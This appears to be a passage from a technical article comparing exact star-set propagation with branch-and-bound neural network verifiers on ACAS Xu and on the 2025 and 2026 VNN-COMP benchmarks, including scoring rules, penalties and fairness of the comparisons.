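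| Depth-first enumeration, 12 threads | 180 |
| Neurify | 173 |
| Depth-first enumeration, 1 thread | 166 |
| Marabou, divide and conquer | 112 |
| NNV, exact stars | 90 |

By 2020, exact set propagation was faster than Reluplex even without extra cores. With a single thread and ten minutes per instance, depth-first enumeration solved 166 instances. Reluplex, also without parallel processing, had solved 161 in Yang and colleagues' test with five hours per instance. The computers were different, but that can hardly offset a time limit 30 times as long.

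Neurify was a much stronger competitor. On property 1 it never took more than 47 seconds, while depth-first enumeration took up to 408. All seven of Neurify's timeouts were on property 2. Depth-first enumeration solved four of those seven in about two seconds or less, and the others in 24, 83 and 125 seconds. On properties 2 to 4, Bak and colleagues found that their program was generally faster when a run took more than about two seconds. On easier instances, part of the gap was startup time. Their Python program took 0.6 seconds to start, and Neurify, written in C++, could solve 80 instances in that time.

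Bak and colleagues also ran the remaining six properties, each of which applies to one network. Property 6 counts as two instances because its input set consists of two boxes.

| Property | Verdict | Depth-first, seconds | Neurify | NNV, exact stars | Marabou |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Holds | 13 | 12 | 671 | 1,969 |
| 6, first box | Holds | 67 | 3 | 6,230 | 12,425 |
| 6, second box | Holds | 76 | 1 | 7,612 | 17,755 |
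| 7 | Violated | 5,948 | 804 | No result | No result |
| 8 | Violated | 0.7 | 64 | No result | No result |
| 9 | Holds | 88 | 393 | 12,576 | 15,235 |
| 10 | Holds | 12 | 1 | 457 | 2,795 |

The results for Property 9 show the risk of judging a method by one implementation, as Bak and colleagues point out. NNV and the depth-first program explored the same 338,600 paths, but NNV took about 143 times as long. Comparing NNV with Neurify would suggest that the solver's approach is 32 times faster, but the depth-first program, which also uses set propagation, is more than four times faster than Neurify.

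One more tool, ERAN, combines over-approximation with mixed-integer programming. It took 318 seconds on property 9 after cutting the input set into 6,300 parts. ERAN's developers had chosen that number specifically for this property, and the 318 seconds do not include the time they spent finding it.

The depth-first program used GLPK, a free linear programming solver, which may have slowed it down. Some other tools used Gurobi, which is probably faster. The program grew into nnenum, which later gained an option to use Gurobi, according to *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024), and was still competing on ACAS Xu that year.

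### How fair were the comparisons?

Hoang-Dung Tran and Taylor Johnson co-authored all four papers, so the evidence comes from one group of collaborators who were developing set propagation tools. Developers know their own program best and spend more time improving it. Bak and colleagues chose their shortcuts by measuring them on the same 180 instances they used for the final comparison, and they acknowledge the risk of fitting the program to the benchmark. The competing tools ran with default or recommended settings, though Yang and colleagues note that the best settings for ReluVal and for Marabou's divide-and-conquer mode vary by network.

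However, the papers also reported results that favoured competing tools. ReluVal has the best times among the complete tools in the NNV paper's table, and Bak and colleagues call Neurify the clear winner on property 1. They also found that all the tools in their comparison agreed on the verdicts.

The running times are also hard to compare because the tools did different amounts of work. NNV and the face lattice program computed the whole output set, while the solvers only had to decide whether the property held. The extra work made set propagation look slower, but it is useful to anyone who needs the whole set. The depth-first program is easier to compare with a solver because it stops at the first violation.

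Yang and colleagues' time of 255 seconds for property 2 has the opposite problem. Their program reused the output sets from property 1, so this time isn't comparable with the times of solvers that started from scratch.

The choice of properties matters just as much. Property 1 accounts for a quarter of the 180 instances and holds by a wide margin (on network 1,1, the score that it limits to 1500 always stays below 1). Including it therefore favours solvers like ReluVal and Neurify, while leaving it out, as the NNV tool paper did, favours set propagation. Bak and colleagues report their results with and without it, and the comparison with Neurify is quite different between the two.

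### Images and later solvers

An ACAS Xu network has five inputs, so success there is weak evidence that a method will work on image classifiers. Tran and colleagues also tried exact stars on five classifiers of handwritten digits, each with 784 inputs. They looked for the largest change to every pixel that provably leaves one image's label the same. For the smallest classifier, with 140 neurons, exact stars could prove this for changes of up to 0.0058 on a scale from 0 to 1. Beyond that, the program ran out of memory. For the other four, it reached the one-hour limit without an answer. One of these had 250 neurons, fewer than an ACAS Xu network, so the number of neurons alone doesn't explain the failure.

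Tran and colleagues didn't include a solver in the experiment because they considered Reluplex unsuitable for so many inputs. The experiment therefore shows a limit of exact stars but doesn't compare the two approaches on images.

The four papers also came too early to test β-CROWN and the other solvers that optimise their bounds on a GPU. Mixed-integer programming appeared only once, in the ERAN run on property 9. Set propagation outperformed Reluplex and Marabou, but ReluVal and Neurify came close to it or beat it with much simpler bounds, which could still be improved.

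## Which approach solves more of the current competition benchmarks?

Branch and bound with bound propagation now solves the most instances in the annual competition, VNN-COMP, which includes solvers that run on GPUs. Tools built on exact star sets do about as well on a few benchmarks, mostly those where only a few inputs can vary, but solve far fewer instances on most others. The size of this gap is a less reliable measure of the methods than it seems, because scores also depend on hardware, bugs, missing features and how the organisers check counterexamples.

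### How the competition awards points

A benchmark is a group of related instances, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for each correct verdict and loses 150 for each wrong one. A timeout or an "unknown" scores zero, and speed earns no bonus. The organisers usually don't know the correct verdict in advance, so if two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has to supply a valid counterexample.

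The organisers then divide each tool's points on a benchmark by those of the best tool and multiply by 100. Negative totals count as zero. The final score is the sum over all benchmarks, so Cersyve, with 12 instances, counts as much as SafeNLP, with 1,080. A tool loses more points for one wrong verdict on Cersyve than it would earn for getting all 12 right.

All tools run on rented Amazon machines that cost the same. Teams can choose a machine with 64 virtual processors, 256 GB of memory and no GPU, or one of two machines with a GPU and fewer processors. They also choose their tool's settings, which can differ between benchmarks. A benchmark enters the regular track if at least half the teams vote for it.

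### The 2026 ranking

The regular track had 24 benchmarks in 2026, so the highest possible score was 2,400. Ladner and colleagues report results for 13 tools, including these ten:

| Place | Tool | Main method | GPU machine? | Score | Instances solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | Branch and bound with bound propagation | Yes | 2344.0 | 3,164 |
| 2 | vibecheck | Mixture of both approaches | Yes | 2278.6 | 3,108 |
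| 3 | PyRAT | Zonotopes with splitting | Yes | 1813.6 | 2,679 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | Clause learning with bound propagation | Yes | 1725.5 | 2,637 |
| 5 | NNV | Sampling and star sets | Yes | 1149.5 | 1,991 |
| 6 | CORA | Zonotopes with splitting | Yes | 1055.5 | 1,776 |
| 7 | Bright | Branch and bound with bound propagation | Yes | 1000.5 | 2,048 |
| 8 | n2v | Star sets and a gradient attack | Yes | 984.5 | 1,677 |
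| 9 | SuperSimple | Gradient attack and bounds, no splitting | No | 665.3 | 1,551 |
| 11 | nnenum | Star sets with early bounds | No | 489.3 | 1,378 |

PyRAT propagates sets and came third, so propagating sets is not a handicap in itself, although PyRAT's sets are approximate. The three star-set tools, which can also compute exact sets, came fifth, eighth and eleventh.

SuperSimple is a deliberately basic tool that Konstantin Kaulen, one of the competition's organisers, entered as a baseline. It searches for a counterexample by following the network's gradient, then tries to prove the property with CROWN bounds, and stops if both fail. It still solved 1,551 of the 3,373 instances, more than nnenum, so a large share of the instances don't require a complete verifier. But on ACAS Xu, SuperSimple solved only 92 of 186 instances, while nnenum solved 183.

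nnenum scored 1,855 points less than α,β-CROWN. It returned correct verdicts on only 12 of the 24 benchmarks, and about three fifths of the gap comes from the other 12. At least four of these contain sigmoid, softmax or trigonometric functions, for which no exact reachable sets made of polytopes exist. On the 12 benchmarks where nnenum did solve something, α,β-CROWN scored the full 1,200 points and nnenum 489.3.

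### nnenum's 58 penalties

Part of nnenum's low score comes from 58 results that the organisers counted as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. Of these, 54 were on SafeNLP, two on MalBeWare (malware classification), and one each on ACAS Xu and Cersyve.

SafeNLP tests classifiers that could act as filters for chatbots, for example to recognise when a user asks whether the chatbot is human. Another model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers. The input set is a box around a sentence and its rephrasings, and the classifier must give the same answer everywhere in the box. nnenum solved 841 of these instances, which would have given it a score of 77.9, but the 54 penalties reduced this to 2.9.

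In 2026 the organisers began requiring the inputs of counterexamples to meet the specification exactly, and many of the penalised results may have been counterexamples that did not. nnenum had 579 violations accepted on SafeNLP that year. Adding the 54 penalised results gives 633, close to the 636 accepted without penalty in 2025.

NeuralSAT's results support the same conclusion. The 2025 and 2026 reports list the same version of NeuralSAT, but its penalties on SafeNLP rose from 0 to 86. Its 573 accepted violations and 86 penalised results add up to 659, and the benchmark contained 662 violations. Without the SafeNLP penalties, NeuralSAT would have scored 1814.7, about one point more than PyRAT.

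The penalties didn't change nnenum's place. If all 58 results had counted as "unknown", its score would have been about 617, still the eleventh highest. The stricter check also can't explain why nnenum proved only 262 SafeNLP properties in 2026, down from 340 in 2025, or why it solved fewer MalBeWare instances. The 2026 version seems to have been weaker on several benchmarks, so the 2025 results are often a better indication of what the method can do.

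### Results by input dimension and network

The next table lists the number of instances solved in 2026, with nnenum's 2025 results for comparison. Each benchmark had the same number of instances in both years, but some of the instances changed. A dash means that the team did not enter its tool for that benchmark or that the tool solved no instances.

| Benchmark | Inputs | Network | Instances | α,β-CROWN | NNV | nnenum | nnenum, 2025 |
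|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TLL | 2 | Fully connected, up to 67 million parameters | 32 | 32 | 20 | 14 | 18 |
| Cersyve | 2–6 | 1,000 to 4,000 parameters | 12 | 12 | 5 | 3 | – |
| LinearizeNN | 4 | Image generator and controller | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | Six layers of 50 | 186 | 186 | 177 | 183 | 186 |
| cGAN | 5 | Image generator and a network that checks its images | 21 | 20 | 11 | 1 | 17 |
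| LSNC-ReLU | 6 | 275 parameters | 80 | 80 | 9 | – | – |
| SafeNLP | 30 | One layer of 128 | 1,080 | 1,080 | 899 | 841 | 976 |
| SAT ReLU | 2–100 | One hidden layer | 100 | 100 | 50 | 31 | 44 |
| NN4Sys | 1–308 | Up to 37 million parameters | 194 | 194 | 31 | 22 | 22 |
| Collins RUL | 400–800 | Convolutional | 62 | 62 | 62 | 62 | 62 |
| CORA | 784 or 3,072 | Seven layers of 250 | 180 | 152 | 104 | 22 | 23 |
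| CIFAR-100 | 3,072 | Deep convolutional | 200 | 160 | 105 | – | – |
| MalBeWare | About 4,000 | Fully connected or convolutional | 150 | 150 | 136 | 87 | 137 |
| MetaRoom | 5,376 | Convolutional | 100 | 99 | 96 | 52 | 51 |
| TinyImageNet | 9,408 | Deep convolutional | 200 | 177 | 90 | – | – |
| VGG16 | 150,528 | Convolutional, 138 million parameters | 18 | 18 | – | – | 15 |

The table broadly supports the rule that star sets work best with few inputs. In 2025, nnenum matched α,β-CROWN on all 186 ACAS Xu instances, which have five inputs, and all 60 LinearizeNN instances, which have four.

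The Collins RUL networks take 400 to 800 sensor readings over time and estimate how long an aircraft component will last. The robustness properties let only 2 to 16 of these readings change, so their input sets have few dimensions. nnenum solved all 62 instances in both years.

MetaRoom shows the opposite effect. Its networks recognise objects in a room, and the original question was whether they still do so when the camera moves slightly along one axis or turns about another. A single number describes each movement, but the competition's version gives each of the 5,376 pixel values its own lower and upper limit. The resulting box contains all the images the camera could take and many it could not. This replaces a one-dimensional set with a 5,376-dimensional one, which is particularly bad for exact set propagation.

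NNV solved 96 MetaRoom instances, while nnenum solved 52. Both use star sets, so something other than the representation must explain most of the difference. NNV can try several over-approximations before it resorts to exact sets.

### Two inputs and 67 million parameters

The TLL benchmark is an exception to the rule about few inputs. Its networks have only two inputs, yet nnenum proved in 2025 just 1 of the 15 properties that hold, and in 2026 just 3 of 20. But it found all 17 violations in 2025 and 11 of 12 in 2026.

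A two-level lattice (TLL) network computes affine functions of its inputs, takes the smallest value within each of several groups, and outputs the largest of these minima. The biggest networks in the benchmark have 64 affine functions and 64 groups. Their output always equals one of the 64 functions, and programs designed for this architecture can verify these networks quickly.

A general verifier works only with the network's ReLUs. To find the smallest value in a group, the network has to compare affine functions, and the result of each comparison changes at a line where two functions are equal. With 64 functions, there are up to 2,016 such lines, which can divide the plane into as many as 2,033,137 pieces. Exact set propagation has to enumerate these pieces even if many share the same output formula.

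Each piece also takes a lot of computation. The benchmark's author, James Ferlez, stored the networks in fully connected form because many tools cannot read the original structure. Most of the weights in this form are zero. Unless a program skips the zeros, passing one star through 67 million weights takes about 200 million multiplications (one per weight for the centre and one for each of the two basis vectors).

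Cutting the input square into smaller boxes works much better. With only two inputs, each cut noticeably shrinks the box, and the verifier can stop cutting any box once its bounds prove the property there. α,β-CROWN, vibecheck, PyRAT and NeuralSAT all solved every TLL instance.

### Small networks with large input sets

nnenum proved none of the six Cersyve properties that hold, although Cersyve's networks, with two to six inputs, are even smaller than those of ACAS Xu. Each network combines a controller, a model of the system it controls, and a function meant to certify that the system stays safe. The input set is the whole range of states, as it was for ACAS Xu property 7, so there is no narrow input box to make most neurons stable. The networks also contain connections that skip layers, which nnenum's developers began to support only in 2026. The results don't show which of these problems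 mattered more.

The LSNC-ReLU benchmark tests whether a controller keeps a drone stable. It looks well suited to exact set propagation because it has only six inputs and 275 parameters. Only α,β-CROWN and vibecheck proved any of its properties. NNV found nine violations but proved nothing, and nnenum's team did not enter the benchmark. NNV's failure is some evidence against exact set propagation, but the time limit averaged only about 27 seconds per instance, and α,β-CROWN's developers had proposed the benchmark.

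The NN4Sys results are also hard to interpret. Some of the benchmark's networks have a single input, yet nnenum solved only 22 of 194 instances in both years. The benchmark covers several computer-systems tasks, such as finding records in a database, and some of its networks contain sigmoids or complicated internal structures. A tool that can't process these layers fails for reasons that have little to do with the number of pieces.

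### 138 million parameters

VGG16 has 138 million parameters, about 10,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network, and takes images of 150,528 values as input. In 2025, nnenum solved 15 of the 18 VGG16 instances, compared with 18 for α,β-CROWN and 14 for PyRAT.

This is possible because the properties range from changing a single input value to changing the whole image. The first layer of VGG16 outputs about 3.2 million numbers. If one input value can change, a star after this layer has a centre and one basis vector, which take up about 51 MB. If every value can change, the basis has 150,528 columns and would take up almost 4 TB, but only 256 GB is available. Kaulen and colleagues do not say which three instances nnenum missed, but those with many changing values are the most likely.

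The result also depends on the version of the tool. nnenum's developers reduced the memory that convolutions need and entered the VGG16 benchmark again in 2026, but nnenum has no results on it. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties that year.

### Missing counterexamples on CORA

The CORA benchmark, named after the verifier whose team proposed it, contains classifiers of digits and other small images. nnenum solved 23 of 180 instances in 2025 and α,β-CROWN solved 153, which looks like a decisive failure of star sets with many inputs. However, most of the gap comes from the violations:

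| | Properties proved | Violations found |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, 2025 | 22 | 131 |
| nnenum, 2025 | 19 | 4 |
| α,β-CROWN, 2026 | 25 | 127 |
| nnenum, 2026 | 21 | 1 |
| SuperSimple, 2026 | 21 | 126 |

nnenum proved almost as many properties as the winner. It fell behind because it found hardly any counterexamples, and finding them did not require branch and bound. SuperSimple found 126 with a standard gradient attack, which starts from an image, computes which small pixel changes would raise a wrong label's score, makes those changes and repeats.

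An attack of this kind could run before any verifier, whatever its proof method, so a star-set tool with a good attack could have solved about 150 CORA instances. n2v, which combines star sets with a good attack, solved 145 in 2026. When most instances are violations that an attack can find, the total number of verdicts is a poor measure of how well a method proves properties.

### Why SAT ReLU defeats enumeration

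SAT ReLU, the benchmark built from 3-SAT formulas, is a fairer test of proof methods because half of its properties hold. In 2026, α,β-CROWN, vibecheck, NeuralSAT and Bright solved all 100 instances. nnenum proved 3 of the 50 properties that hold and found 28 of the 50 violations, down from 9 and 35 in 2025.

The number of pieces is the likely cause here. The part of the network that restricts each input to 0 or 1 must change slope at least once between those values, so each input has at least two pieces. The largest networks have 100 inputs and therefore at least 2^100 (about 10^30) combinations of pieces, which is too many for any program to enumerate, however little memory it uses.

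A solver can rule out many combinations at once, because if a few choices make one clause of the formula false, the remaining variables don't matter. CORA, which propagates zonotopes, also proved all 50 properties, so a set-based tool can rule out many combinations at once if it bounds the output before splitting everything.

### Verdicts without proofs

A tool can earn points for proved properties without proving them. SobolBox samples a network's outputs, uses optimisation to look for extreme values, and reports that a property holds if none of the outputs it finds comes close to violating it. Its developer describes these verdicts as unsound. In 2026 it still scored 100 on both the TLL and LinearizeNN benchmarks, because its guesses were right.

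On CIFAR-100 in 2025, NNV reported that the property held in 190 of 200 instances, while α,β-CROWN proved only 100 and found 29 violations. NNV left only 10 instances open, so the two tools must have given opposite verdicts on at least 19, and one of them must be wrong on each. This is probably because NNV uses conformal prediction, which gives only probabilistic guarantees.

The scores for these 19 depended on how the organisers treated rounding. Kaulen and colleagues found that some counterexamples violated a property on one machine but not on another, so they published two sets of results. The first accepted a counterexample only if the output violated the property, with no tolerance for error, when the organisers ran the network. The second allowed an error of 0.000001.

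| NNV on CIFAR-100, 2025 | Proofs accepted | Penalties | Points | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tolerance | 190 | 0 | 1,900 | 100 |
| Small tolerance | 171 | 19 | -1,140 | 0 |

Under the first rule, NNV had the best result on the benchmark and reduced α,β-CROWN's score to 67.9, but it scored zero under the second. The change also moved NNV from ahead of nnenum in the overall ranking (796.4 to 740.3 without the tolerance) to behind it (697.3 to 740.8 with the tolerance).

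CORA and NeuralSAT were affected as well as NNV. SoundnessBench contains networks with hidden counterexamples that ordinary attacks tend to miss. In 2025, α,β-CROWN found a violation in all 50 SoundnessBench instances, yet CORA reported proofs for 18 of them and NeuralSAT for 12. All 30 reported proofs counted as correct without the tolerance and as wrong with it.

The 2026 rules treat the input and the output differently, as described earlier, and NNV received no penalties that year. But a wrong proof can still go unpenalized if no tool finds a counterexample. On ViT, a benchmark of image transformers, ACT from the University of New South Wales reported that all 200 properties held, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. No tool found a violation, so ACT received full points and α,β-CROWN received 61.5, which accounts for most of the 56 points that α,β-CROWN lost in the whole regular track. Someone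 should check ACT's ViT result independently, because ACT proved only 35 properties on CIFAR-100, where α,β-CROWN proved 127.

### Processors, startup time and tuning

nnenum runs on a CPU and the four highest-ranked tools use GPUs, which makes it hard to separate the method from the hardware. PyRAT provides a rough test, because its team moved it from a CPU machine to a GPU machine between 2025 and 2026. It then proved 163 NN4Sys properties instead of 40, and 39 SAT ReLU properties instead of 9. The developers also changed the program in other ways, so the GPU may deserve only part of the credit.

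A GPU did not guarantee a good result in the past. *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) reports that α,β-CROWN won with a GPU, but the next four places went to PyRAT, Marabou, nnenum and NNV, which all ran on CPU machines. NeuralSAT came last of eight with a GPU, then second in 2025 with the same basic method, so changes of this size must come largely from the implementation and the choice of benchmarks.

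Equal rental prices also don't make the comparison entirely fair. König (2025) points out in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification* that a GPU tool uses the whole GPU for one query, while a CPU tool can run a separate query on each core. Someone with thousands of properties to check might therefore get more verdicts per hour from a CPU machine than the competition results suggest, because the competition measures only whether each instance finishes within its time limit.

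Startup time affects published running times much more than it affects the score. In 2025, α,β-CROWN took 6.4 seconds to find one typical ACAS Xu violation and nnenum took 1.1. Startup alone took 6.0 and 0.9 seconds, respectively, so the searches took about 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. The organisers adjust the time limits for startup time, which doesn't otherwise affect the score.

The 2026 running times already exclude startup time. They also show how much the solvers have improved on the three ACAS Xu networks that took up almost all of ReluVal's time on property 2.

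| Property 2 on network | Verdict | α,β-CROWN, seconds | nnenum, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,3 | Holds | 12.9 | 67.0 |
| 4,2 | Holds | 3.9 | 67.9 |
| 5,3 | Violated | 0.5 | 14.6 |

These times may understate what star sets can do. In 2025, nnenum settled each of the first two instances in under six seconds, including startup, while NeuralSAT took 92 and 21 seconds and PyRAT took 110 and 57.

Teams also tune their tools to different degrees. NNV's developers choose a sequence of methods for each benchmark, while NeuralSAT's developers say their tool needs no tuning. A team's familiarity with a benchmark may also improve its score. The α,β-CROWN team proposed or co-proposed seven of the 24 benchmarks in the 2026 regular track, and nnenum had results on only one of those. Stanley Bak's group, which develops nnenum, proposed three others, on which nnenum scored well above its average in 2025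 (81.0 on cGAN, 100 on LinearizeNN and 83.3 on VGG16).

### Do strong tools solve the same instances?

A tool that ranks lower by number of instances solved can still be useful if it solves instances that higher-ranked tools do not. König tested this with eight complete verifiers, including α,β-CROWN, Marabou and nnenum, on 79 image classifiers. The verifiers had to show that small changes to an image could not change its label. König ran them with default settings, as an ordinary user would, and the experiments took about 16 years of CPU time and one year of GPU time.

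At least one of the five CPU tools solved 1,913 of the 2,500 instances with ReLU networks for handwritten digits, but only 42 were solved by all five. A single weak tool could explain this low overlap, so König also measured marginal contribution, which is the number of additional instances a group of tools solves when another tool is added. By this measure, the strongest tools complemented each other.

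The same pattern appeared in the 2022 competition results. nnenum and PeregriNN, another verifier for ReLU networks, had similarly strong results on fully connected networks, but each solved many instances that the other did not.

The 2026 results leave much less room for this. The 12 benchmarks on which nnenum solved something contain 2,177 instances, and α,β-CROWN solved all but 30 of them. Even if nnenum had solved all 30, adding it would have raised the total by only 1.4%. Each tool is still faster on some instances. α,β-CROWN was faster on the hard ACAS Xu property 2 instances, but for property 3 on network 1,4, nnenum took 0.24 seconds and α,β-CROWN took 1.42. Both times are far below the 116-second limit, so the difference earned nnenum no points.

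This estimate applies only to the 2026 time limits and the benchmarks that nnenum could process. On harder benchmarks, α,β-CROWN still leaves many instances unsolved. It solved 38 of 60 instances in a set of image classifiers that Kaulen had chosen partly because they were difficult for α,β-CROWN, and vibecheck solved 33. Combining the tools could help, but the published totals don't show whether the two solved the same instances.

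### No points for the exact set

The competition awards points only for verdicts, so its results provide almost no evidence of how well star-set tools compute exact sets or find every violating input.

Tools also get no credit under this format for reusing work. If several properties concern the same network and input set, a tool must treat each as a separate instance with its own time limit. Ladner and colleagues suggest that future competitions include a mode where tools process instances in batches. If a batch included several such properties, a tool that stores its stars could check them all after one run, as Yang and colleagues did with ACAS Xu properties 1 and 2.
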